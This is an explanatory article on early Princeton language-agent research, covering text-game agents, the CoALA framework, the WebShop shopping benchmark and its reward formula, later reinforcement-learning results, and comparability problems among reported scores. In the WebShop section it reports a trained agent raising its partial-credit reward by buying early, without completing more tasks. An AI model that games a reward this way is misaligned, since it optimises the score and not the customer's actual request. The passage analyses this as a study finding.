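# Princeton NLP's early language-agent research: WebShop, ReAct, Tree of Thoughts and InterCode

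## What a language agent is, and the text games the group began with

A language agent is a system in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions in an environment and receives the results. A language model alone takes in text and produces more text. In an agent, a surrounding program called the scaffold treats part of that text as a command, runs it, and adds the result to the model's next input. The command might be a search query on a shopping site or a line of code for a terminal. The coding and browsing assistants of 2026 work this way.

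Several early designs and tests for language agents came from the natural language processing group at Princeton University, especially from Shunyu Yao, a doctoral student there from 2019 to 2024, and his adviser Karthik Narasimhan. In 2022 and 2023, they and various co-authors produced WebShop (a simulated shop with over a million products), ReAct (written reasoning between actions), Reflexion (retrying a task with written notes on past failures), Tree of Thoughts (search over partial solutions) and InterCode (writing code with feedback from running it). Before that, Yao and Narasimhan worked on text adventure games, and their findings about those games strongly influenced their next work.

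### The terms, with Zork as the example

Zork I is a text adventure that Infocom released in 1980. The player reads a description of a place and types a short command. In one scene, the game describes a living room with a nailed-up door, a trophy case and a large oriental rug. If the player types "move rug", the game displays a message that this has revealed a trap door.

Here the game is the *environment*, which the agent acts in and which responds according to its own rules. The command is an *action*, and the text that comes back is an *observation*. Like other text games, Zork also awards points for progress, and these numerical scores are *rewards*. The later Princeton environments instead give one reward between 0 and 1 for the outcome. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, with every observation and action in order.

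Researchers usually write this down as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has six parts, (S, A, T, O, R, γ):

- S is the set of states. A state s contains everything that is true of the environment at one moment, such as where every object in the game lies.
- A is the set of actions a.
- T is the transition function. If the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ = T(s, a).
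- O is the set of observations o, the part of the state that the agent gets to see.
- R is the reward function, r = R(s, a).
- γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The agent tries to maximize the expected discounted total reward, E[Σ γᵗrₜ]. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and "partially observable" means that the agent sees o but never s. *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* (Gu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Zork I. The living room can look the same before and after the player has dealt with a dark place elsewhere, but whether to go down through the trap door depends on which visit it is. An agent that looks only at the latest observation can't tell the two visits apart, so it needs some memory of what came before.

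There are two main ways to train an agent. In *imitation learning*, researchers collect recorded human actions and train the model to assign those actions a high probability in the same situations. This requires no reward, but the model learns the humans' mistakes too. In *reinforcement learning*, the model learns from the outcomes of its own attempts. The version that matters for text games learns a function Q(o, a), which estimates the total discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes action a after seeing observation o. After each step, the algorithm compares the old estimate with r + γ max Q(o′, a′), the reward received plus the discounted best estimate from the new position, and adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference. Over 100,000 or a million steps, the estimates improve, at least for the game it trained on.

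Prompting does not change the model's weights. In *few-shot prompting*, the user puts a few worked examples in the input before the real question, and the model continues the pattern. In *chain-of-thought prompting*, the model is prompted to write intermediate reasoning steps before its answer.

### CALM: a language model that suggests moves

OpenAI's GPT-2 was new when Yao came to Princeton. In his doctoral thesis, *Language Agents*, Yao (2024) recalls telling Narasimhan that GPT-2 looked promising and "should just solve text games". Narasimhan said "Sure." He had published on such games in 2015.

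The difficulty is the number of possible commands. A chess program can list its legal moves, but Zork I recognises 697 words, which makes more than 200 billion four-word commands, nearly all of them useless (such as "eat troll with egg"). An action is *admissible* if the game can parse it and it changes the state, that is, if T(s, a) ≠ s. Jericho is a research collection of human-written text games by Matthew Hausknecht of Microsoft Research and colleagues. Its software tries combinations of verbs and objects at each state and gives the agent a list of those that work. Researchers call this list a handicap because it gives the agent help that human players don't get.

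*Keep CALM and Explore* (Yao, Rao and colleagues, 2020) used GPT-2 to remove the need for the list of valid actions. The model, called CALM (Contextual Action Language Model), was trained on transcripts from ClubFloyd, a group of people who meet to play text games together. The researchers gathered 426 transcripts covering 590 games and removed every game they planned to test on. In a simple form of imitation learning, the model received the previous observation, the previous action and the current observation, and learned to predict what the humans typed next.

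At each step, CALM proposed 30 commands, drawing on GPT-2 for general patterns in what people do with objects such as rugs and lanterns. A second, smaller network, the Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network (DRRN), chose among the 30 and learned through reinforcement learning which commands earned points in that particular game.

CALM and DRRN together earned an average of 9.4% of the available points on 28 Jericho games. The best earlier system that also worked without a list of admissible actions, a program of hand-written rules named NAIL, earned 5.6%. Two agents that had the list averaged higher (13.0% and 10.8%), although CALM beat both of them on eight games. Each part of the system seems to have helped. The score fell to 6.8% without GPT-2's earlier training on general text, and to 1.8% when a random choice among the 30 commands replaced DRRN. GPT-2 without the ClubFloyd transcripts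 could not produce commands that the games would parse.

The new finding was that general knowledge from text carried over to games the model had never seen. CALM still played poorly, earning 30.4 of 350 points on Zork I and none on nine of the 28 games.

### The hash experiment

Half of that system was still a reinforcement learner that had to practise each game from scratch. In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) took the language away to test whether the learner picked up anything about language as it practised.

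They used DRRN with Jericho's list of valid actions and replaced the text of every observation and action with a hash. A hash function turns a string into an integer without regard to its meaning. The integer seeds a random number generator, which produces a vector of random numbers, and the agent receives only that vector. The same text always gives the same vector, but changing one word gives an unrelated one. A person playing Zork in this form would see only a stream of codes such as 0x6fc and would find the game hopeless.

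The agent averaged 25% of the maximum score across 12 games with hashes and 21% with real text. It did worse with hashes on only one game, Zork I, where it scored 35.5 points against 39.4 with real text.

The safer reading is that the two versions performed about equally, not that hashes are better. Most of the gap comes from one small game, Pentari, where the score rose from 26.5 to 51.9 out of 70, and there were only three training runs per game. When the researchers varied the games' random seeds from one episode to the next, both versions averaged about 17%. Equal scores are still a problem, because if an agent does as well without any words, its score can't be evidence that it understands them.

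In a further test, Yao and colleagues cut each observation down to the name of the current location, and the average final score dropped to 12%. The agent needed to tell situations apart, which it could also do with hashes. It was memorising which action had worked in each situation and using the text as a label for that situation.

The researchers blamed the usual experimental setup for this. The agent was tested on the same game it had trained on, where events mostly unfold the same way each time, so memorising worked. The list of valid actions kept the choices few enough to memorise and removed the hardest language problem, coming up with a sensible command. They recommended testing the agent on games it had not trained on and having it generate its own commands.

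There was also a hint that meaning could help under other conditions. One variant was also trained to work out which action led from one observation to the next, which forced the network to keep some of the text's content. The researchers moved the text-reading part of a Zork I agent to Zork III and retrained the rest for 10,000 steps. With the additional task, the agent scored around 1 point out of 7, against about 0.3 for hashes. Agents trained from scratch on Zork III for ten times as long reached about 0.4. These tiny scores on a single pair of closely related games don't establish much, but they are in the expected direction.

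Eighteen months later Gu and colleagues, with Yao as joint first author, narrowed the claim. They took six games in which partial observability was likely to be a problem and gave DRRN an additional hash that encoded where the agent was and what each room had looked like on the last visit. The average score rose from 28% to 36%. When they removed the parts of the network that processed text and left only hashes, the score fell to 21%. Replacing their approximate hash with one of the game's true hidden state raised it only to 22%, so missing information was not the cause of the low score.

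Hashes alone had worked in 2021 but failed here because the two agents used them differently. The 2021 agent hashed the observation, inventory and location separately, so two situations with the same inventory still had something in common. The 2022 agent without its text readers had a single code for the whole state, so opening a window by an inch gave it an entirely new state. Reading the text lets an agent treat similar situations similarly. Text games therefore reward reading to some degree, but in the standard setup an agent could do about as well as its rivals without it.

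### From games to websites and code

Yao drew two conclusions in his thesis. The first was that programs can overfit to small, closed environments, so agents need environments that are larger and closer to practical use. The group tried to build these with WebShop and InterCode.

The second concerned agents and led Yao to define language agents more narrowly than most people do, as those that "process observations to actions via internal mechanisms of natural language reasoning". Taking in and producing text isn't enough, so DRRN doesn't qualify even when it reads real text. A robot that receives its camera images as captions and reasons about them in words would qualify. The discussion below uses the broader meaning from the start of this section, because later tests have cast doubt on how much the written reasoning contributes.

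The idea of adding written reasoning also came from the games. In Latent Space's 2024 podcast interview *Language Agents*, Yao dates a first prototype of ReAct to around November 2021. It did not work well because the games were too hard. He returned to the idea during an internship at Google, where it worked with Wikipedia and simpler household games instead of Zork.

Language models have since become much better at text games. In mid-2025, GPT-5 played 25 Infocom games without hints in *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) and passed 37.8% of the checkpoints on average. In February 2026, *Playing With AI* (Gerrits, 2026) tested models on Zork I, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, scored about 75 of 350 points. The latest version of the *TALES* suite (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which covers models from late 2026, reports far higher scores. GPT-6 Astra earns 66.9% of the points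 on 54 Jericho games within 500 steps, and Claude Opus 5.5 earns 57.0%. Following a walkthrough for the same number of steps earns 95.8%.

Neither model practised the games the way DRRN did, but memory again contributes to the score. The agents of 2021 memorised a game by playing it repeatedly, whereas a model of 2026 may have read the solution during training. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning summary for its first step in Zork I included the words "I know the classic walkthrough". Cui and colleagues therefore want newly written games that no model can have seen. They also measured the effect of supplying a list of valid actions. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 18% on a set of simple cooking games without the list and 39% with it.

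### The people and the papers

Hausknecht co-wrote both early text-game papers. Howard Chen and John Yang, fellow students at Princeton, joined for WebShop, and Yang later led InterCode. Thomas Griffiths, a cognitive scientist at Princeton, worked on Tree of Thoughts and on the framework described below. The Google co-authors joined through Yao's internship. Jeffrey Zhao, Dian Yu, Izhak Shafran and Yuan Cao worked on both ReAct and Tree of Thoughts, and Nan Du worked on ReAct. Narasimhan co-wrote every paper in this list.

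- October 2020: CALM, by Yao, Rohan Rao, Hausknecht and Narasimhan.
- March 2021: the hash experiment, by Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht.
- July 2022: WebShop, by Yao and Chen as joint first authors, with Yang and Narasimhan.
- October 2022: ReAct, by Yao, Narasimhan and the five Google co-authors.
- March 2023: Reflexion, by Noah Shinn and colleagues. Yao described it to Latent Space as mostly Shinn's work. Shinn had already posted a first version when the two began to collaborate.
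- May 2023: Tree of Thoughts, by Yao, Griffiths, Narasimhan and four of the Google co-authors.
- June 2023: InterCode, by Yang, Akshara Prabhakar, Narasimhan and Yao.
- September 2023: CoALA, by Theodore Sumers and Yao as joint first authors, with Narasimhan and Griffiths.

### CoALA: a common vocabulary

By the autumn of 2023 there were dozens of language agents, and nearly every paper used its own terms for their parts. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (CoALA), by Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), proposed a shared vocabulary.

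They borrowed it from an older branch of AI. From the 1970s on, researchers built agents out of if-then rules (if the room is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off, turn on the furnace). A *cognitive architecture*, such as the program Soar, added memories and a procedure for deciding which rule to apply. The authors compare a language model to a huge store of such rules with probabilities attached: given this text, continue with that. If so, the structures that once organised hand-written rules might also organise a language model.

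CoALA describes an agent by its memory, its actions and its decision procedure. *Working memory* holds what the agent needs for the current decision, such as the latest observation, its goal and any reasoning so far. *Long-term memory* lasts beyond that decision and can be episodic (records of past attempts), semantic (facts about the world) or procedural (skills, which sit partly in the model's weights and partly in the agent's code). A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the scaffold has to store what the agent needs to remember, unless someone retrains the model.

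*External actions* affect or consult the environment. *Internal actions* involve only the agent's own memory, and there are three kinds. Reasoning writes new text into working memory, retrieval copies something from long-term memory into working memory, and learning writes to long-term memory. The *decision procedure* is a cycle in which the agent proposes one or more actions, evaluates them, selects one and executes it. The resulting observation starts the next cycle.

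CALM fits this scheme well. GPT-2 proposed 30 commands, DRRN evaluated them with Q-values, and the agent selected one at random, favoring those with higher values. ReAct, which came two years later, has a simpler decision procedure. It proposes a single action and carries it out. The table shows which part each later system contributes.

| System | What it is | Part it adds, in CoALA's terms |
|---|---|---|
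| WebShop | Environment | External actions on a website: searching and clicking |
| ReAct | Agent | Reasoning as an internal action alongside external ones |
| Reflexion | Agent | Learning: notes on failed attempts go into long-term memory |
| Tree of Thoughts | Agent | A decision procedure that proposes several thoughts, evaluates them and selects among them |
| InterCode | Environment | External actions in the form of code, with the output as observation |

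CoALA is a way of describing agents, and Sumers and colleagues ran no experiments with it. Some of the same people created both CoALA and the Princeton systems, so it is not surprising that it fits them. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that its categories are blurry in places. For example, Wikipedia could be part of an agent's memory or part of its environment, and they suggest deciding by who controls it. The live site, which strangers can edit at any time, is environment, while a private copy that only the agent can write to may count as memory. Similarly, running code on an outside machine is an external action, but they would class running it in the agent's own sandbox as a kind of reasoning. By that rule, how to classify the last row of the table depends on whose computer the code runs on.

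## WebShop: a simulated shop with over a million products

Text games were small enough for an agent to memorise. Websites offered more varied language, but earlier web tasks either covered only a few pages or needed a person to judge each result, which made training slow and expensive. For *WebShop*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built a simulated online shop that avoided both problems. The agent receives a request for a product, searches the shop, reads product pages and buys something. A program then scores the purchase, so the agent can practise thousands of times without a person judging each attempt.

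### How the shop works

The researchers scraped 1,181,436 products from amazon.com in five categories: fashion, makeup, electronics, furniture and food. A product's title and details total 263 words on average. Some products have *options* to choose before buying, such as size or colour.

Each product also has *attributes*, short phrases such as "soft sole" or "dry skin" that the agent never sees. To find them, the researchers ranked the two-word phrases in each category with TF-IDF, a measure that favours phrases common in one text and rare in the others. They read the top 200 per category, removed those that were meaningless ("oz ml") or vague ("hair color"), and kept 670 in total. Products have an average of about three attributes each.

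Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, wrote the instructions for 15 cents each. For each instruction, a worker saw a product's title, category, attributes and options, and wrote a request for that product in everyday language. They produced 12,087 instructions, averaging 16 words. Every instruction has a price limit higher than the product's real price. The researchers kept 500 for testing and 1,000 for tuning, which left 10,587 for training.

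The site has four types of page:

| Page | What it shows | What the agent can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A search bar | Enter a query |
| Results | Ten products at a time, up to 50 | Open a product, turn the page, go back to the search bar |
| Item | Title, price and options | Choose options, open the details, buy, go back to the search bar |
| Item detail | The description or other information | Return to the item page, go back to the search bar |

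An agent can take only two kinds of action, search[query] and choose[button]. It picks a button by its text, so it doesn't have to move a mouse. Choosing "buy" ends the episode. People used the site in a browser, while the agents received a stripped-down text version of the same pages.

The search engine uses BM25, a standard formula that scores a text by how many of the query's words it contains, with rare words counting for more. The same query always returns the same products in the same order, which makes experiments repeatable. But the engine is fairly crude. If the agent uses the whole instruction as its query, the product the worker was describing appears in the first ten results nearly a third of the time, and more than half the time it isn't among the 50 results at all.

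### The reward, with a pair of sneakers as the example

The agent gets its reward when it buys:

r = r_type × ( |U_att ∩ Y_att| + |U_opt ∩ Y_opt| + 1[y_price ≤ u_price] ) / ( |U_att| + |U_opt| + 1 )

U_att, U_opt and u_price are the attributes, options and price limit in the instruction. Y_att, Y_opt and y_price are the attributes, options and price of the purchased product. 1[…] equals 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 if it isn't. The fraction is the share of the requirements that the purchase meets, and r_type lowers it if the agent bought the wrong type of product.

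One instruction is to find black-and-blue sneakers under 90 dollars that are good in the rain and have puffy soles. This specifies two attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole"), one option (the colour "black and blue") and the price limit, so the denominator is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. The reward for buying sneakers that meet every requirement is 4/4 = 1. For the same sneakers in white, it is (2 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.75.

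Yao and colleagues report two figures for each agent. The *task score* is the average reward times 100, and the *success rate* is the share of episodes with a reward of exactly 1. An agent that got everything right except the colour in every episode would have a task score of 75 and a success rate of zero.

The type factor, r_type, exists because very different products can share attributes. Butter and plant-based meat may both be "cruelty-free" and "non-GMO" and come in packs of two. The program therefore compares the nouns in the titles of the purchased and intended products, and checks whether they share a broad category and a detailed Amazon category. If the titles share no nouns, r_type is 0 and so is the whole reward. If they overlap by less than 0.1, r_type is 0.1. A waterproof, soft-soled garden boot in black and blue might then earn 0.1 instead of 1, or 0.075 in the wrong colour.

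The formula in the paper's appendix also has a middle value of 0.5, which it seems to assign to the wrong products. As printed, it gives 0.5 to products whose title and both categories match, and 1 to the remaining ones. The exact product the worker had in mind would then earn at most 0.5, so nobody could succeed. The intended rule is presumably to halve the reward when a product fails these checks. The white sneakers would then earn 0.375 if they failed the checks and 0.75 if they passed.

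### The agents of 2022

The simplest agent, the *rule baseline*, searches for the exact text of the instruction and buys the first result without choosing any options. It succeeded on 9.6% of the test instructions but had a task score of 45.6, which gives an idea of how much partial credit such a simple strategy can get.

The second agent used imitation learning on 1,012 recorded shopping sessions. It combined two language models because writing a query and clicking a button are different problems. BART, a model that turns one text into another, learned to write queries from 1,421 pairs of instructions and human searches. BERT, a model that turns text into vectors, learned to choose buttons from 9,558 human clicks. BERT computes a score S(o, a) for each button a on a page o, then converts the scores into probabilities.

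This agent succeeded on 29.1% of the instructions. Most of its ability to choose came from BERT's earlier training on general text, since the success rate fell by nearly two-thirds when the researchers started that network from random weights. Replacing BART's queries with the plain instruction lowered the success rate by only about three points.

The third agent added reinforcement learning to the second. The researchers froze BART and had it propose ten queries, from which the BERT network chose one. They borrowed this arrangement from CALM, in which GPT-2 had proposed commands for DRRN to choose from. Training then minimised

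−(Rₜ − V(oₜ)) log π(aₜ | oₜ),

where π is the agent's probability of taking action aₜ, Rₜ is the discounted reward that followed, and V(oₜ) is the network's own estimate of the reward to expect from that page. Actions that led to more reward than expected became more likely. Reinforcement learning without the imitation stage did worse than the rule baseline.

| | Task score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
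| Rule baseline | 45.6 | 9.6% |
| Imitation learning | 59.9 | 29.1% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% |
| All human participants | 75.5 | 50.0% |
| Human experts | 82.1 | 59.6% |

The "experts" were the better half of the Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualifying test. Only eight people, five of them experts, took part in the human evaluation. The best succeeded 69.5% of the time and the worst 10%, so the human figure depends a lot on who took part. Yao and colleagues attributed many failures to impatience, since the weaker workers tended to buy the first plausible product without checking its options.

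### Why reinforcement learning didn't raise the success rate

The success rates of the two trained agents differ by 0.4 points, or two instructions out of 500, so reinforcement learning made essentially no difference to success. It raised the task score by 2.5 points and shortened the average session from 9.4 steps to 4.8, with the agent opening fewer products and running fewer searches. The agent's scores for attributes, product type and price all rose, but the share of requested options it got right fell from 45.2% to 38.9%, compared with 73.9% for experts.

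Partial credit probably explains this. The training was designed to increase the average reward, and it did, but an agent can increase that without completing more tasks. Sneakers bought without selecting a colour still earn 0.75, and options are the hardest part of the task because sellers name them inconsistently. In one test, the instruction asked for a hand-painted pillow cover in "gingko light", 20 by 20 inches. A human looked at several products, went back to the first one and found the colour under the name "nudes (gingko light)", which took 17 steps and earned a reward of 1. The agent searched, opened a product and bought it, and earned 0.25. Any discount factor below 1 also favours buying early.

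Yao and colleagues then tested whether the agents were failing at searching or at choosing. They wrote a program, the *choice oracle*, that could read the hidden attributes and the reward function. Given a query, it tried every product in the results with every combination of options and bought the best one. This took hundreds or thousands of steps per task.

| Query given to the choice oracle | Success rate |
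|---|---|
| The plain instruction | 85.4% |
| BART's best query | 84.2% |
| The human expert's first query | 85.6% |
| The human expert's last query | 87.8% |

When the plain instruction was used as the search query, the rule baseline succeeded 9.6% of the time and the oracle 85.4%. So the results usually included a winning product, but the agents failed to recognise it or to select the right options. Better queries added only two or three points. The experts had the same difficulty to a lesser degree. Their last queries returned a winning product 87.8% of the time, and they bought one 59.6% of the time.

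### The test on Amazon and eBay

To test whether skills learned in WebShop carry over to real sites, the researchers ran the agents on amazon.com and ebay.com with 100 test instructions and no further training. A script fetched each page, rewrote it in WebShop's text format and translated the agent's choice back into a web address. The agent could only search and open products on the real sites. The script recorded any click on an option or on "buy" without sending it, and the researchers scored the purchases by hand using WebShop's formula.

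| | Amazon: score / success | eBay: score / success |
|---|---|---|
| Rule baseline | 45.8 / 19% | 31.7 / 7% |
| Imitation learning | 61.5 / 27% | 58.2 / 21% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 65.9 / 25% | 62.3 / 21% |
| Humans | 88.2 / 65% | 79.7 / 40% |

The trained agents did nearly as well on Amazon as in the simulation and somewhat worse on eBay, which bans some goods and sometimes returned nothing for a long query. On Amazon, imitation learning led the rule baseline by only eight purchases out of 100, which could be chance. Its lead on eBay is less likely to be chance. The rule baseline did twice as well on Amazon as in WebShop, probably because Amazon has a better search engine. The agents took under 8 seconds per task on Amazon, while people took 815.

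So the agents' ability to pick products from their descriptions transferred, at least between sites that sell similar things. The script did the messy work of turning real web pages into a short text with a list of buttons.

### What the automatic reward gets wrong

The reward compares strings of text, and it can be both too strict and too generous.

WebShop's automatic reward is too strict about synonyms. If the instruction includes "lightweight" and the product page has "easy carry", the program gives no credit for the match. Yao and colleagues rescored 100 sessions by average workers and 100 by experts by hand, accepting synonyms. The average workers' score hardly moved, from 74.9 to 76.3, but the experts' score rose from 81.5 to 89.9. The automatic reward had therefore scored the most careful shoppers too low, and the true gap between experts and agents in 2022 may have been larger than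 reported.

The WebShop paper concludes that the automatic score is a reasonably close lower bound on real performance. However, its manual check was not well suited to finding scores that were too high. The manual rules differed from the automatic ones mainly by adding points for synonyms, so a purchase that had scored too high would usually have kept its score.

The reward can also give full marks for a product that the worker never had in mind, and the oracle's results show that this must be common. With the plain instruction as the query, the intended product is missing from the results more than half of the time, yet the oracle succeeded on 85.4% of the instructions. Some other product must therefore have earned the full reward for at least a third of the instructions. This is often reasonable, because many shirts satisfy a request for a red shirt. But the formula counts only the listed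 attributes, the options and the price, so any other wish in the instruction has no effect, except indirectly through the product type. An attribute also counts as met when the phrase is in the product's listing, even if the seller's description is false.

The WebShop paper points out that some option names, such as "d17(dedicated right, back)", are so unusual that an agent can find the product by searching for the name and ignoring the rest of the request.

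### WebShop as a training ground

For the next two years, many researchers used WebShop to test large models that they prompted rather than trained, beginning with ReAct, the Princeton group's next system. These tests often used fewer instructions. *THREAD* (2024), for example, used 100, as earlier prompting papers had. *Grounded Language Agent for Product Search via Intelligent Web Interactions* (2024) instead describes training an agent in the shop, with or without human demonstrations.

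Training became popular again in 2025. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They started from GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), in which the model makes several attempts at the same instruction, here eight, and learns from the differences between them. Each attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the standard deviation. If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so before the division each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely.

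GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same credit, even though a failed session may have begun with an excellent search. Feng and colleagues' method, GiGPO, adds a second comparison, between the discounted rewards that followed the actions different attempts took on the same page. This is possible because all eight attempts start from the same page and often return to the same pages later.

In the paper's example, the agent opens the wrong product from a page of results in one attempt, then goes back, opens the right one and succeeds. In another attempt, it clicks "next page" and fails. Of these three actions on the results page, opening the right product gets the most credit. Opening the wrong product gets less because the reward came longer after it, and clicking "next page" gets the least.

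In this training, a fully successful purchase earns 10 points and anything else earns 0, with a deduction of 0.1 for an invalid action. Giving no partial credit removes the incentive that had made the 2022 agent buy too early. The training only works if the model sometimes succeeds beforehand, because it can't learn anything from a group of eight failures. The 7-billion-parameter model started with a success rate of 7.8%, which was evidently enough, and reached 66.1% with GRPO and 75.2% with GiGPO. Feng and colleagues also tested two much larger models with prompts alone. GPT-4o reached 23.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 35.9%.

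Many papers in 2026 used the same two small models and tried to improve on GiGPO, usually by assigning credit to individual actions more precisely. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization*, compared actions on similar pages as well as identical ones and reached 76.5% with the larger model. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TAPO*, also trained the model to predict the next page and reached 77.9%. Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, adjusted the credit for each action according to the site's immediate response and reached 78.9%.

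*Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) reports the highest figure, 82.6% with the 7-billion-parameter model, and 80.2% with the smaller one. The method starts from recordings of successful sessions. The agent first takes over near the end, when it might only have to choose a size and buy. Once it does this reliably, training moves the starting point back a few steps, and repeats this until the agent can complete most tasks from the beginning. In a second phase, the agent practises from situations it reached by itself.

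At each of these points, the method tries two different continuations so that it can credit reaching a promising page separately from finishing the task from there. With the smaller model, the backward phase alone reached 68.8%. The second phase raised this to 74.7%, and the separate credit accounted for the rest of the gain. The method needs successful recordings and the ability to restart a session in the middle, which is easy in a simulation but hard in a real shop.

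### Are the 2026 figures comparable with the human 59.6%?

A small trained model's reported score is now 23 points higher than that of the human experts of 2022 and 47 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but both comparisons need qualification.

Du and colleagues nominally use the same test instructions, the 500-task test split, but they draw 128 of those tasks at random for each of three runs and average the results. Their standard deviation of 1.2 points covers repeated evaluations of one trained model, not repeated training. With 128 tasks, chance produces a standard error of about 3.3 points per run, or roughly 2 for the average of three. That is small compared with a 23-point lead, but it matters for the small differences between methods.

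Most of the competing figures are copies from earlier papers. The GPT-4o and Gemini rows from 2025 reappear unchanged in all four of the 2026 papers described above. Copied figures for trained models are less consistent:

| Paper | GRPO, 7B | GiGPO, 7B | The paper's own method, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues (2025) | 66.1% | 75.2% | GiGPO |
| Fang and colleagues | 67.2% | 74.8% | 76.5% |
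| Li and colleagues | 66.1% | 75.2% | 77.9% |
| Huo and colleagues | 75.0% | 78.4% | 78.9% |
| Du and colleagues | 66.1% | 72.8% | 82.6% |

Huo and colleagues took their GRPO figure from the paper on another method, GraphGPO. It is nine points higher than the figure in Feng and colleagues' paper for the same method and model, a bigger difference than most of the claimed improvements. Huo and colleagues also allow 30 steps per session, while Feng and Du allow 15. Du and colleagues list GiGPO at 72.8%, the result of its weaker variant. They leave out GraphGPO, which Huo and colleagues list at 80.3%, above their own method. The November result is 2.3 points higher than that GraphGPO figure. In Huo and colleagues' table, a method called HGPO has the same numbers for both model sizes in every column, which looks like a copying error.

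Some researchers are more careful. He, Feng and colleagues (2026) introduced HGPO in *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* and gave separate results for the old and new versions of the shared training software. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes new runs of GRPO, GiGPO and HGPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its figure for GiGPO is 67.6%, almost the same as the original 67.4%. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) includes a new run of GraphGPO under matched settings but uses copied figures for the other methods.

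It is harder to establish whether the agents of 2025 and 2026 had to search the full catalogue. Feng and colleagues and Du and colleagues both describe WebShop as having over 1.1 million products, but neither group specifies which product file its runs loaded. WebShop's design makes the product data easy to replace, and a smaller catalogue would make searching much easier.

An example in Feng and colleagues' appendix makes a direct comparison with the 2022 human figure risky, though one example isn't conclusive. Its instruction asks for a men's tuxedo shirt "with color: heather grey, and fit type: youth, and size: 3t". This reads like a template that a program filled in from the product's data, not like a request from a crowd worker. It also gives the options exactly as they appear on the buttons, which removes much of the difficulty that the 2022 agents failed to overcome. The first page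 of results for this shirt includes a women's pullover and a Mickey Mouse T-shirt, which would be less surprising in a small catalogue than in one with over a million products.

Another reason for caution is the 2022 choice oracle, a program that had access to the reward and could try every product in the search results. It reached 85.4% with the plain instruction as its query. An agent that gets within three points of that in 15 steps is either extremely good at choosing or working on easier tasks. Unlike the oracle, the agent can search more than once, but better queries had added little.

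The human experts also had no 15-step limit. Their sessions averaged 11.3 steps, and one reached 114. Unlike the trained agents, they didn't practise on thousands of instructions against the same reward, which underrated their purchases. It's plausible that trained agents now earn a higher reward than crowd workers would, but Du and colleagues didn't test people under the same conditions as their agents, so their figures don't establish this.

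### What the gap between trained and prompted models means

Later papers repeat the 35.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it dates from May 2025 and doesn't measure current models. Newer models don't always do better on WebShop. According to *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a prompted Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters reached 17.2%.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents*. They tested GPT-4.1-mini, a small commercial model, on a different set of 100 instructions with the full catalogue, and it succeeded on 30%. They then let the system collect written notes from practice tasks and add the relevant ones to the model's prompt, without changing its weights. This raised the success rate to 42% at best.

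Some of the notes only explained how the site works. In one task, the agent found the right pillow covers, opened the page with their features and tried to buy from there. WebShop only allows purchases from the main item page, so it returned an error. The agent kept clicking "buy" until its 15 steps ran out. With notes explaining the rule and how to get back, it completed the purchase in nine steps. A prompted model's low score therefore partly reflects unfamiliarity with the site, which reinforcement learning removes through practice. Half of the failures that remained late in the experiment were purchases of broadly the right product with some detail wrong, such as the size, colour or quantity, a weakness the 2022 agents also had.

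Training can also make an agent narrower. The 2022 split assigns instructions to the training and test sets at random, so the agent is tested on new requests within categories it has trained on. The categories have little in common. According to *Grounded Language Agent for Product Search via Intelligent Web Interactions*, 95.9% of the attributes in fashion occur in no other category. A high score on the usual test is therefore weak evidence that an agent can shop for unfamiliar kinds of products, let alone use another website. Li and colleagues also measured a small drop in accuracy outside the training environments. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, their smaller model's accuracy fell from 59.1% before agent training to 57.9% with GRPO and 56.5% with their own method.

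### What the simulation leaves out

In WebShop, shopping ends when the agent clicks "buy". There is no login, delivery address or payment, and the only penalty for a wrong purchase is a lower reward. Prices and stock never change. The agent gets its instruction once and can't ask what the customer meant, whereas a human assistant who couldn't find "gingko light" would probably ask. Each task is to buy one product, while real customers may want to combine purchases or stay within a total budget.

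The English-language catalogue comes from the American Amazon site, and the tasks don't use customer reviews. Product images matter little because the reward depends only on text, and the researchers told the human shoppers not to judge a match by the image. Removing images from the imitation-learning agent lowered its success rate from 29.0% to 28.4%. Later web and customer-service benchmarks added several elements that WebShop lacks, including a simulated customer who answers questions.

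## ReAct: written reasoning between actions

The trained WebShop agents of 2022 succeeded on fewer than 30% of the test instructions. A few months later, Google's 540-billion-parameter language model PaLM, which had not been trained to shop, reached 40% when given a single worked example. In the example, a person had written short notes between the actions, such as which product looked suitable and why, and the model wrote similar notes as it shopped.

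ReAct, short for "reason" and "act", combines a model's written reasoning and its actions in one stream of text. Chain-of-thought prompting already had models reason in writing, but a model that only reasons can't check its facts. Agents such as CALM could act, but they produced only commands, so they had nowhere to write down a plan. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested the method on two sets of factual questions, a household text game and WebShop.

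### A thought changes the context and nothing else

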